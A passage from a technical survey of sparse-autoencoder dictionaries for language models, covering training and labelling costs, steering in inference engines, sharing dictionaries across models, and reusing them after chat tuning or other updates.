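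Quality looked unchanged on 113 classification tasks and on a test of steering the model with features. A harsher test measured reconstruction error on the first token of a text, where activations are unusually large. On Gemma, this error was 23 times as high as with full precision. Rounding the optimizer's numbers up or down at random, instead of always to the nearest value, reduced it to about twice the full-precision error and added less than 2% to the training time. chanind-goodfire also fitted a dictionary of about a million features on a single GPU, but trained it for only 200 steps and didn't measure its quality.

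### Multi-layer dictionaries

Besides skipping the decoder directions of inactive features, McDougall and colleagues lowered $T$ for their multi-layer dictionaries by starting from finished single-layer SAEs.

The team first combined the features from every layer, which produced many duplicates because several layers often had a feature for much the same concept. It then worked through the layers from first to last, and each time it picked a feature, it excluded the most similar features in later layers. The combined dictionary began with too many active features per token, so the team lowered the target number over 50,000 training steps. The features ended fairly close to where they had started, which suggests that the starting point was good. The team reports that this method shortened training but doesn't say by how much.

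Smaller groups can now afford to train these dictionaries, at least for small models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training them, splits the features across GPUs and compresses the stored activations. One machine with eight GPUs trained a dictionary spanning all 16 layers of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours, using 300 million tokens. At $3 per GPU-hour, that costs about $400.

### A better dictionary for almost the same cost

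Ordinary SAE training penalises reconstruction errors regardless of how much they affect the model's predictions. End-to-end training instead runs the rest of the model on the reconstructed activation and penalises changes in the predicted probabilities. This takes about four times as much compute as ordinary training, and because the model has to run during training, the developer can't collect activations once and reuse them for many SAEs.

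In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs in the ordinary way and added the penalty on predictions only for the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical run. Replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions increases the model's prediction loss, and this short fine-tune removed 20 to 50% of that increase. On Gemma 2 2B, it took about half the time of full end-to-end training and matched or beat it at three of four sparsity levels, but did worse at the fourth, where only 20 features were active per token.

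The fine-tune lowers neither $A$ nor $T$, so its value lies in the better dictionary. How much that helps with steering is uncertain, because steering usually avoids most of the error that the fine-tune corrects. Karvonen also ran SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs. Some SAEs got better at changing one fact about a thing, such as a city's location, without disturbing related facts, but some got worse at removing a misleading cue from a classifier. These experiments covered only Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M.

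### A dictionary for one job

Training on less text lowers both $A$ and $T$. Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* for RadVLM, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes reports on chest X-rays. They wanted the model to make fewer mistakes, such as describing a problem that isn't in the image or missing one that is.

The team saved activations while the model wrote reports on 3,000 X-ray studies, with at most 512 tokens per report. This produced at most 1.5 million activations per layer, over 600 times fewer than in the estimate for the 8-billion-parameter model. Collecting them took about 6 GPU-hours, and training SAEs for ten layers took less than one GPU-hour. The team then spent about 20 GPU-hours switching off candidate features one at a time to see which errors changed. The whole pipeline took about 27 GPU-hours, compared with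 about 350 for improving the same model through reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own outputs.

A general-purpose dictionary takes much more compute to train. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports 116 GPU-hours to train one on 80 gigabytes of web text and Wikipedia, for a single layer of Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model.

The 27 GPU-hours don't produce the same improvement as reinforcement learning. Steering raised a combined quality score by 5.4% on RadVLM, and by 7.2% and 17.0% on two other X-ray models. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues call the gains moderate and don't offer the method as a replacement for further training. With steering, RadVLM's test reports had 654 fewer missed findings but 1,112 more false ones, and the total number of significant errors rose from 15,379 to 16,014. The main score still improved because a recovered finding raises it about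 twice as much as a false one lowers it.

The dictionary is also narrow. In each of the four layers the team steered, 77 to 85% of the 32,768 features were dead, leaving about 5,000 to 7,500 in use. Those features come from English X-ray reports, so they are unlikely to include one for Chinese or for a classical literary style. They improved reports on a second collection of chest X-rays without retraining, but the team hasn't tested other kinds of scan. Steering the model on an unrelated task would probably require harvesting new activations, training new SAEs and searching for features again.

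### Evidence from larger models

The savings with the clearest measurements come from models far smaller than the ones people now use.

| Saving | Term it lowers | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from a smaller model's SAE | $T$ | GPT-2 medium (about 0.4 billion parameters) |
| One SAE per group of layers | $L$ | Pythia 1B |
| Fewer bits per number | $T$ | Qwen2.5 3B |
| Text from one narrow task | $A$ and $T$ | RadVLM (8 billion) |
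| Starting from single-layer SAEs | $T$ | Gemma 3 27B |
| Harvesting through an inference engine | $A$ | Kimi K2 Thinking (about 1 trillion) |

On larger models, developers still reduce training cost mainly by covering fewer layers. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) describes dictionaries of about a million features for three of the 48 layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 3.2 billion tokens for each layer. That model has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion on each token. Even at 8 billion parameters, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers only the first nine layers of Alibaba's Qwen3, though it covers every layer of the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter versions. The paper describes training a full suite for a large model as still highly resource-intensive.

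Savings from skipping unnecessary arithmetic will probably carry over to larger models, because the calculation is the same wherever the activations come from. Savings from grouping and stitching are less certain, because they depend on how similar two layers or two models are, which developers would have to measure again for each large model. Low precision falls in between, since its errors depend on how large the activations get, which varies from model to model.

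The cost of covering all 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model would fall by about three quarters, from under $2,000 to around $450, if 16 groups, a stitched start that halves $T$ and the 1.41-fold speed-up could be combined without reducing each other's savings. Harvesting would then account for 30% of the total, so further cuts to $L$ and $T$ would help less. None of these studies tested this combination, and the losses in quality could also add up.

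A complete list of features would still require a lot of compute or storage. The lower estimate for training a billion-feature dictionary at one layer was 23 times the compute used to train the model. A stitched start and lower precision would reduce that to about 8 times. Splitting the dictionary into 128 parts could in principle reduce the compute from 23 times to about a fifth of the model's training compute, but the dictionary would still have 8.2 trillion parameters to store and would reconstruct activations less accurately than a top-k SAE of the same width.

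## What does it cost to label features and to steer with them in service?

Describing all 131,072 features in a dictionary costs between about $20 and $450 in calls to a language model, and testing the descriptions properly costs roughly ten times as much. A developer who wants only one feature can skip the labels and find it in about a minute. Once the model is in service, adding a saved direction takes almost no extra memory or time, but running a whole SAE on every token requires more of both.

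### How a language model labels a feature

The features in a newly trained dictionary come unlabeled, and there are far too many for people to read examples of each one, so researchers usually have a language model label them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used pipeline from the research group EleutherAI.

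The first step was to run the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature was active. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this would take about half a GPU-hour, or less than $2. Some features are too rare to appear in so little text. In a dictionary of 131,072 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% were never active, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. With passages of 1,024 tokens instead of 256, only 5% were never active.

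The pipeline then gives a language model 40 short passages that activate the feature, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asks what they have in common. One feature was active on "will return to", "circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the model described it as words for movement or change, often a return. Using only the strongest examples tends to produce a description that is too narrow, while sampling from the whole range of strengths can produce one that is too vague.

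Finally, a language model tests the description on new texts. There are three common tests:

- **Detection:** the model reads the description and decides which texts activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing:** the texts come with some tokens marked, and the model decides whether the marks are in the right places.
- **Simulation:** the model predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation with the real strengths. This older test needs about 30 times as much input as detection.

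### The bill for one dictionary

EleutherAI counted the tokens each step uses and priced them for two commercial models in July 2024. Scaled to 131,072 features, its prices give these totals:

| Step | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Describe every feature | $21 | $450 |
| Detection or fuzzing on 5 texts per feature | $16 | $330 |
| Detection or fuzzing on 70 texts per feature | $230 | $4,700 |
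| Simulation on 5 texts per feature | $620 | $12,600 |

The 70-text row matters because EleutherAI tested each feature on 70 texts, while its price list covers a single prompt with five. Its estimate of $8,500 for labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet roughly covers one description and one five-text test per feature, so thorough testing would cost several times more.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet may not be worth its higher price for writing descriptions. Paulo and colleagues found that its descriptions scored little better than those of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model. They estimated that descriptions cost $200 per million features with their setup, or $26 for this dictionary. A developer could also run the labelling model locally. EleutherAI measured about three seconds per description on one workstation GPU, which comes to five days for the whole dictionary.

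Labelling features can cost more than training the dictionaries. Describing and testing the features for all 32 layers with GPT-4o mini would cost about $8,000, compared with under $2,000 for training. A judge model that reasons at length costs far more. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a cost of $28.76 for judging 141 features of a protein model, or about 20 cents each. At that rate, judging one dictionary of 131,072 features would cost about $27,000.

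Researchers who only want to compare dictionaries can label a sample of features. Ghilardi and colleagues labelled 64 per SAE, which is enough for an average score. But a developer who wants to look up a feature by name needs labels for the whole dictionary. Some of these labels are free to download, since Paulo and colleagues released theirs for several Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B dictionaries.

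### How far to trust a label

A label can score well without being precise. In detection, the texts that don't activate the feature are usually random, so even a loose description can rule them out. When EleutherAI used texts that activated the ten most similar features instead, accuracy fell from over 80% to about chance. Part of the drop may have occurred because similar features can be active on the same texts, and the test didn't filter out this overlap. Still, a developer with eleven San Francisco features probably can't choose among them by reading their labels.

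The way researchers build the tests also affects the scores. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their labels. The software had cropped most of the activating texts so that the strongest token sat in the middle. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached 97.9% balanced accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the language models doing the scoring. The stored tests don't include the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code. The language models rarely followed this shortcut in the few cases that could have revealed it, so their scores may still reflect the descriptions, but a developer can't tell that from the score alone. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) also attributes most of the variation in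 such scores to choices in the labelling pipeline.

A more basic problem for steering is that these labels describe the text that activates a feature, while a developer wants to know what happens when the feature is turned up. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation, though the text that activates it has no simple pattern. For such cases, they propose generating text with and without the intervention and measuring how much the steered text raises the probability a language model assigns to the feature's description. This test detected effects for many features that looked meaningless from their inputs. It is a better guide for steering, but it requires generating steered text for every feature tested.

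### Finding one feature without labelling the rest

Contrasting examples avoid most of this expense, because the developer only has to find features related to one property. Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2026), in *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, used up to 200 passages on a topic, such as medicine, and 200 general passages from Wikipedia. If $a_i$ is the average strength of feature $i$ on the topic and $r_i$ its average on the general text, the feature's score is

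$$s_i = \frac{\max(a_i - r_i,\ 0)}{\max_j\,(a_j - r_j)}$$

The feature most specific to the topic scores 1, and features that are no stronger on the topic than elsewhere score 0. The setup took 62 seconds per topic, compared with 334 seconds to fine-tune the model. On the 8-billion-parameter model, processing 400 passages of 100 tokens each would take about six GPU-seconds, costing less than a cent.

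The developer also has to choose a steering strength, which normally means generating text at many strengths. Joshi and colleagues instead took a steering strength that worked on GPT-2 and scaled it by the average strength of active features in the new model. A steering strength of 5 worked on GPT-2 but had no effect on Gemma 3 1B, where active features were about 160 times as strong. Across four small models, the scaled strengths achieved 93 to 99% of the topic gain found by a full search.

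However, the method ignores features that fewer than 20 of the general passages activate, so it can miss rare ones. The topic scores also measure vocabulary more than whether the text makes sense. One steered GPT-2 output about finance was little more than a string of currency amounts, and the paper reports a substantial loss of fluency at the settings with the highest topic scores.

Developers can check effects directly if they spend more. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues spent 20 GPU-hours, or $60, generating about 200,000 X-ray reports with features switched off, 100 for each of about 500 candidates at each of four layers. The candidates were the features whose strength differed most between good and bad reports. The search also found side effects that a label would not show. Switching off feature 1925 at layer 16 slightly reduced errors about where a finding was, but it added 0.37 missed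 findings per report. The team never named the features because it selected them by their effect on errors.

*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) searches several layers at once. It compares texts that show a behaviour with texts that don't, and links features in successive layers that have SAEs if the features are active on the same text and have similar directions. It keeps up to 30 links that are more common in texts with the behaviour, then averages the directions of the linked features at each layer. With 500 examples, this took about 38 seconds on one GPU for Gemma 2 2B. That time excludes SAE training because the team used published SAEs.

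### Running the dictionary or adding one direction

The cost of steering in service depends on how much of the SAE has to run for each token. The 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 billion operations per token and fills 16 GB of memory at two bytes per number. For a dictionary of 131,072 features at one layer, the extra cost is:

| What runs on each token | Memory | Extra operations |
|---|---|---|
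| Whole encoder and decoder | 2.1 GB | 13% |
| Whole encoder and a few directions | 1.1 GB | 7% |
| One encoder row and one direction | 16 KB | 0.0001% |
| One direction | 8 KB | 0.00005% |

Dictionaries for all 32 layers would take up 69 GB, more than four times as much as the model, while storing only one direction per layer would take about a quarter of a megabyte.

Adding a fixed multiple of a feature needs only the bottom row of the table. Clamping also needs the feature's current strength. Computing that strength takes one row of the encoder if the SAE uses thresholds, but the whole encoder if it uses top-k.

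Passing the activation through the SAE can also make the output worse, unless the developer adds back the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues skipped that step and blended the SAE's edited copy into the activation. Quality dropped sharply once the copy made up a quarter of the blend.

### Why the measured overheads differ

Reported slowdowns range from almost nothing to a factor of sixteen:

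| Study | What runs on each token | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Saadatinia and colleagues | One saved vector at each of four or five layers | Same as an ordinary steering vector |
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | SAEs with 32,768 features at four layers | Under 5% more time |
| Joshi and colleagues | One SAE | 6.20–6.64 seconds per token, against 0.40 for a fine-tuned model |

The figure of under 5% is plausible. The four encoders together hold about half a billion numbers, or 7% of the model's size, and the decoders use only the directions of active features. Generating text also involves work besides matrix multiplication, so the autoencoders' share of total time can be lower than 7%.

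Most of the sixteenfold slowdown probably comes from unoptimised research code. Joshi and colleagues attribute it to the SAE's forward pass, but their dictionaries belong to small models, and a GPU should run one in about a millisecond. Even the unsteered speed of 0.40 seconds per token is very slow for models of this size. At the measured steering speed, a 500-token reply would take more than 50 minutes instead of about three, and after about 45 tokens the delay would outweigh the time saved by not fine-tuning.

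Their method doesn't need the SAE at run time at all. It adds $\alpha s_i$ to the strength of every feature, whatever the text. Since the decoder only multiplies and adds, the edit always changes the activation by the same vector:

$$v = \alpha \sum_i s_i\, d_i$$

A developer could compute $v$ once, save it and add it to the original activation, which would also avoid the reconstruction error. Saadatinia and colleagues do much the same with their averaged directions. This shortcut doesn't work for the X-ray method, which sets some strengths to zero and doubles others, so the size of each change depends on the token. The encoder is worth running only when an edit has to depend on the text.

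### Steering inside an inference engine

A research script usually runs one model for one person, so a hook can change every activation that passes through it. Steering is harder in the inference engines that companies use to serve many people. vLLM, a popular open-source engine, doesn't by itself let developers read or change activations. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in that adds this ability.

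One difficulty is that the engine processes tokens from many users in one batch. If one customer wants formal English and another wants no steering, the engine has to treat their tokens differently within the same forward pass. For token $t$, which belongs to request $r(t)$, it must compute

$$h'_t = h_t + \alpha_{r(t)}\, v_{r(t)}$$

with $\alpha = 0$ for anyone who hasn't asked for steering. vLLM Hook has default settings for the layers, strength and vector, and each request can override them. Memory is hardly a constraint, since a thousand different vectors for one layer of the 8-billion-parameter model take up only 8 MB.

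The prerecorded GPU operations that interfered with Goodfire's harvest also interfere with steering, because ordinary hooks don't run when a recording is replayed. *Breaking the Ice* (2026) explains that replaying the operations avoids the delay of launching each one separately, and that vLLM makes a separate recording for each batch size. Goodfire could turn the recordings off for its harvest, but steering mostly happens while the model is writing, when the recordings help most. vLLM Hook therefore builds the steering step into the recording. Ko and colleagues describe the remaining slowdown as small but give no figure.

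Large models also run across several GPUs, which may each compute part of a layer's update before combining the results. If every GPU added the steering vector to its part, eight GPUs would apply it eight times. The engine has to add the vector after the parts are combined, making the same change to each GPU's copy of the result.

Engines may also save the results computed for the start of a prompt and reuse them for other requests that begin the same way. Steering the prompt changes those results in every later layer, so the engine has to keep steered and unsteered versions separate. Otherwise one customer's steering could affect another's reply.

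vLLM Hook's steering component loads its vector from a file, so a direction saved from a dictionary should work as well as any other steering vector. Clamping a feature would probably require a new component that contains at least part of the encoder. With a top-k SAE it would need the whole encoder, and the extra gigabyte per layer would come out of the memory that the engine uses to serve more people at once.

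## Why does a dictionary fit only one model, and can one be shared?

A dictionary's directions are lists of numbers whose meaning depends on the coordinate system that the model's training run happened to produce. Another model therefore needs its own directions, even for the same concepts, but models can share a dictionary's numbering and labels. In the most thorough test so far, SAEs that shared them across four small models explained about 3% less variance than separate SAEs did.

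### The same concept in different coordinates

Later layers read an activation $h$ by multiplying it by learned matrices. Suppose $L$ is one of them, and someone changes the model so that all its activations come out rotated by a matrix $R$. Replacing $L$ with $LR^{-1}$ cancels the rotation:

$$(L R^{-1})(R h) = L h$$

The rotated model writes exactly the same text, but every feature points in a new direction. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, explain why stretching some directions more than others doesn't cancel as a rotation does. Current language models rescale each activation to a standard size before reading it, so only rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale cancel. All rotated versions predict text equally well, so the training objective doesn't favour any of them. Training also starts from random numbers, so there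 is no reason to expect two separately trained models to end up in the same orientation.

A two-dimensional example shows what this does to steering. In model A, "Chinese text" has direction (1, 0) and "formal style" has direction (0, 1). Model B represents the same two concepts, but its coordinates are rotated by about 74 degrees, so Chinese text has direction (0.28, 0.96) and formal style (−0.96, 0.28). In B's terms, A's Chinese direction is

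$$(1, 0) = 0.28 \times \text{Chinese} - 0.96 \times \text{formal}$$

Suppose a text contains 3 units of Chinese and 1 of formal style. Its activation is (3, 1) in model A and (−0.12, 3.16) in model B. A developer wants to remove 2 units of Chinese:

| Model | Vector added | Chinese afterwards | Formal style afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 times A's Chinese direction | 1 | 1 |
| B | −2 times A's Chinese direction | 2.44 | 2.92 |
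| B | −2 times B's Chinese direction | 1 | 1 |

With A's vector, model B keeps most of its Chinese and becomes almost three times as formal. The mismatch is usually worse in real models. If two models with 4,096 numbers per activation have unrelated orientations, typically only about 1/64 of a borrowed vector's length lies along the intended concept, and the rest changes other things.

Real models differ in more than orientation. Their activations may have different numbers of dimensions. The models may also differ in depth, so a model with 48 layers has no exact counterpart for layer 14 of one with 32. Their tokenizers may split the same sentence in different places. Activations also differ in scale. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much activations vary among texts of the same kind. The average variance per dimension was about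 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B, so the standard deviation in Gemma is 600 to 800 times as large. A push sized for Llama would therefore have very little effect in Gemma.

### Translating a direction

Models with different coordinates can still arrange their concepts in a similar pattern. To test this, Murphy and Brostow took several thousand words and computed the direction that most increases a model's tendency to write each one. They used 6,000 words to find the rotation that best lined up two models, then rotated the first model's directions for 300 other words and used them to steer the second model.

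Steering toward one word also makes related words more likely, so the team compared the side effects of the rotated vectors with those of the second model's own vectors. Across 56 pairings of models from different families, the correlation was 0.78 in middle layers and 0.72 in late ones. A map that could also stretch and skew the space did only slightly better, at 0.85 and 0.78. When the team fitted the rotation on deliberately mismatched words, the correlation disappeared. A rotation therefore accounts for most of what a linear map can transfer between these models.

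Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps on ordinary text and used them to translate directions for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Translated steering vectors had 44 to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vectors. Directions for detecting a concept transferred better, keeping 81 to 91% of their above-chance performance. An SAE needs detection directions for its encoder and steering directions for its decoder, so a translated dictionary would probably be more reliable for detecting concepts than for steering. The stitching that Chen and colleagues used to save training compute depends on linear maps of this kind.

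### Two dictionaries for the same model

Even a single model doesn't have one correct dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random seed that sets their initial weights.

Comparing the results takes some care because the order of features in an SAE is arbitrary. Shuffling them, along with their encoder and decoder directions, gives an SAE that does exactly the same thing. Paulo and Belrose therefore used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose two dictionaries have two features each, with these similarities:

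| | Feature 1 of the second SAE | Feature 2 of the second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 of the first SAE | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Feature 2 of the first SAE | 0.92 | 0.10 |

Taking the best match first would pair the two features numbered 1 and leave a pair with a similarity of 0.10, for a total similarity of 1.05. The Hungarian algorithm pairs each feature 1 with feature 2 from the other dictionary, for a total of 1.82.

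The team ran the algorithm separately on the encoder and decoder directions. A feature counted as shared only if both runs matched it to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions). Only 30% of features were shared in a dictionary of about 131,000 for one feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in a dictionary of 32,768 for Pythia 160M. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in an SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

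Wider dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs that penalise the sum of feature strengths agreed more across seeds than top-k SAEs, and earlier studies of small ones on GPT-2 had found over 90% of features in common. Some of the unshared features are meaningful. For example, one SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, which a language model could identify from its description with 87% accuracy. The most similar feature in the other SAE responded to something unrelated.

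Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give reasons to worry less about this. They trained 96 top-k SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features turned up in nearly every run and 10% in almost none. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 30%, since the model and dictionary were smaller and a match required only similar decoder directions. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones still damaged the reconstruction far less.

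The unstable features also covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each SAE divided that region differently. More training didn't fully solve the problem, since about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Any reasonably trained dictionary should therefore have a usable feature for something as common as Chinese text. Rare and specific features are less dependable.

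### What a feature number means in a safety test

Some researchers hope to use SAEs to check safety properties, for example by listing all of a model's features and confirming that none is involved in lying. Paulo and Belrose point out that this assumes there is a single correct list. Their results suggest treating a dictionary as one useful way, among many, to divide up the activations.

A safety test might require feature 6159 to stay below a certain strength. That number is only the feature's position in one SAE's dictionary, so if an auditor trains a new SAE on the same model, feature 6159 will almost certainly represent something else. Searching the new dictionary for the original feature may not help either, since seven in ten features had no close counterpart when this was measured on Llama 3 8B. The test is repeatable only if it specifies the exact SAE as well as the model and layer.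 Publishing the feature's encoder and decoder directions, along with the examples that identified it, would let others check the result without relying on the number.

A missing feature is also weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. If a dictionary contains no feature for deception, the model may still represent deception, and an SAE trained from another seed might have a feature for it.

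### Crosscoders

Researchers can avoid matching features afterwards by training one dictionary on several models from the start. An early design of this kind is the crosscoder, which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It computes one strength $f_j$ for each feature from both models' activations together, but learns a separate direction for each model:

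$$\hat{h}^{A} = b^{A} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{A} \qquad\qquad \hat{h}^{B} = b^{B} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{B}$$

Feature $j$ is then the same feature in both models, even if its two directions differ. The aim was to find what chat training changes. If a feature's direction in the base model shrinks to zero, the feature should exist only in the chat model. But Minder and colleagues found that a penalty on feature strengths could also shrink a direction to zero when the base model did represent the concept. They largely fixed this by keeping only the strongest features across a batch of texts instead of using the penalty.

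Crosscoders are awkward for steering a single model, because clamping a feature requires running both models on the same text.

### One dictionary for four models

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) removed the need to run every model at once. It trained one dictionary of 32,768 features on four base models (models without chat training): Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. For example, feature 8319 responds to the word "free" in all four models but has a different direction in each.

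The models have different tokenizers, so the team first had to line up their activations. One tokenizer might keep "1989" whole while another splits it into "198" and "9". The software extends the shorter pieces until all four cover the same text, then takes each model's activation at the last token. In 93% of cases a single token from each model was enough. The few failures came mostly from scripts such as Khmer and from very long strings of digits.

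Each encoder then computes a list of strengths, $a_m$ for model $m$, and the training software chooses 128 features for all four models together:

$$I = \text{TopK}_{128}\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}\right)$$

Dividing by the length of each list keeps the model with the largest activations from dominating the choice of features. In a trial without this step, Gemma 3 had 93% of the influence on that choice. The division affects only which features are chosen, and each model still uses its own feature strengths to rebuild the activation.

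Two further training methods make the dictionary usable. For half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the features by itself, which prepares each encoder to work alone later. When Gemma 3 ran alone, the dictionary explained 73% of the variance with this method, but only 16% in a trial without it. Each decoder also has to rebuild its model's activation from the other models' feature strengths, after an adjustment for scale, which pushes each feature to mean the same thing in every model.

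The team compared the result with a dedicated SAE for each model:

| Model | Variance explained, dedicated SAE | Variance explained, SharedSAE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 83.8% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 81.2% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 86.8% | 82.1% |
| Average | 83.1% | 80.3% |

SharedSAE thus keeps 96.6% of the variance that dedicated SAEs explain, with each model running alone. A crosscoder trained on the same four models explained 57%. But the team trained all these dictionaries with many passes over only 3.9 million text positions, less than 1/250 of the billion tokens that researchers often use for one SAE. The gap between SharedSAE and the dedicated SAEs could be larger if the dedicated SAEs had more data.

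The shared dictionary has 478 million parameters, as many as four dedicated SAEs of the same width, because every model still needs its own directions. Sharing saves money because each feature is labelled only once, but labelling this many features and testing the labels costs only about $60 with GPT-4o mini. The greater benefit may be a common numbering, since a test that cites feature 8319 could apply to several models as long as everyone uses the same shared dictionary.

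### Do the shared features mean the same thing?

When the 128 features were selected separately for each model, an average of 59 were the same in all four. Feature strengths had a median correlation of 0.79 between models. When the team instead matched features between SAEs trained separately for different models, the median was about 0.45. Two SAEs trained for the same model with different seeds reached 0.77, close to the shared dictionary's 0.79 across models, though the team tested only one such pair.

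Training directly encourages some of this agreement, so comparing labels is a more independent check. The team described 90 features separately from each model's examples, then compared the descriptions. For 88 of the features, all four descriptions named the same concept. The 90 features weren't a random sample, because the team had looked for ones that several models used in similar ways. In a broader test, only 11% of the shared labels were clear enough to pass the team's threshold, compared with 4 to 10% for the dedicated SAEs.

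Features that respond to the same inputs in different models may still affect the output differently. The team amplified 280 features in each model and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most for each feature. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with zero for mismatched features. The true agreement is probably higher, because a feature for rock layers raised the scores of English geological terms in Gemma 3 and of their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3. The team describes the match in causal effects as partial.

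The team also steered all four models with 12 of the shared features, adding each model's own direction for a feature at several multiples of that feature's usual strong activation. A language model that wasn't given the settings judged whether the concept appeared and rated coherence from 1 to 5. The coherence scores exclude Gemma 3, whose text scored poorly even without steering.

| Strength | Increase in texts showing the concept | Coherence, steered | Coherence, unsteered |
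|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16–22 points | 3.0–3.3 | 3.1–3.6 |
| 2 | 30–42 points | 2.2–2.7 | 3.8–4.3 |
| 4 | about 50 points | text breaks down | 3.8–4.3 |

(The strength-1 tests discouraged the models from repeating themselves, so their baseline differs.)

Pushes of the same size along randomly chosen features changed the rate by at most 4 points. At strength 2, the features for rock layers and for text in capitals worked in all four models, and those for religion, war reporting and nutrition worked in three. Features that detect particular tokens, such as the names of months, did not steer any model at any strength. Each model therefore needs its own steering test, even when the models share feature labels.

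### Adding a new model

To attach another model, the team freezes the shared dictionary and trains only a new encoder and decoder. The new model reads the same text as the original models, and the features they select indicate which ones should be active. Half the time, the new model selects the features itself. The features keep their existing numbers and labels.

| New model | Variance explained, relative to its own SAE |
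|---|---|
| Each of the four original models, added to a dictionary trained on the other three | 0.979 (average) |
| Qwen3.5 2B, which has a different kind of attention in most layers | 0.972 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a chat model | 1.006 |
| Hunyuan 1.8B, from Tencent | 1.010 |

A score above 1 means the shared dictionary explained slightly more variance than the model's own SAE. Adding one of the original models took 45 to 49 minutes on one GPU. Training the new encoder and decoder is worthwhile because simpler methods did much worse. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) maps a new model's activations onto a space that already has labels. When Ognev and colleagues tried a linear map of this kind on Gemma 3, it scored 0.692, compared with 0.984 for their method.

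Other researchers are trying different ways to share a dictionary. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a design that converts each model's activations into a common space, then uses a single encoder and decoder for all the models. Any two models shared about 24 of the 32 features active at a time, even when the SAE hadn't seen one of them in training. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a shared dictionary plus a private one for each model, for concepts that the others lack.

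SharedSAE's results come from models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, using English web text and mainly one depth, about 85% of the way through each model. Only one of the attached models had chat training. It is an open question whether the method works on models a hundred times larger.

Attaching a model also requires saving its activations on millions of tokens, which rules out API-only models for everyone except their providers.

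## Does a dictionary still work after the model is updated?

An old dictionary often keeps working after chat tuning or careful pruning, though it sometimes needs a short round of extra training. It doesn't work on a successor pretrained from scratch. Whether it still works depends on how much the update changed the activations, which can't be inferred from a version number.

| Update | What to do with the old dictionary |
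|---|---|
| Chat tuning | Often usable as it is, and cheap to adapt |
| Further training on a narrow task | Test first, because results vary greatly between models |
| Reinforcement learning | Probably usable or adaptable, but the evidence is indirect |
| Pruning | Usable if the pruning method takes activations into account, with weaker control |
| Repeated training on model-written text | Adapt, then test each feature again |
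| Successor pretrained from scratch | Replace |

### From a base model to its chat version

Chat tuning adjusts the base model's trained parameters, so the chat model starts in the base model's coordinate system. A dictionary trained on the base model still fits as long as the chat model stays close to that system.

The base and chat versions of Mistral 7B, an open model, remain similar. The table compares SAEs with about 131,000 features, each trained on a middle layer of one version and tested on both. The last column shows how much prediction loss rises when the SAE's reconstructions replace the model's activations.

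| SAE trained on | Model tested | Active features per token | Variance explained | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 68.1% | 0.12 |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 60.9% | 0.10 |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 69.2% | 0.08 |
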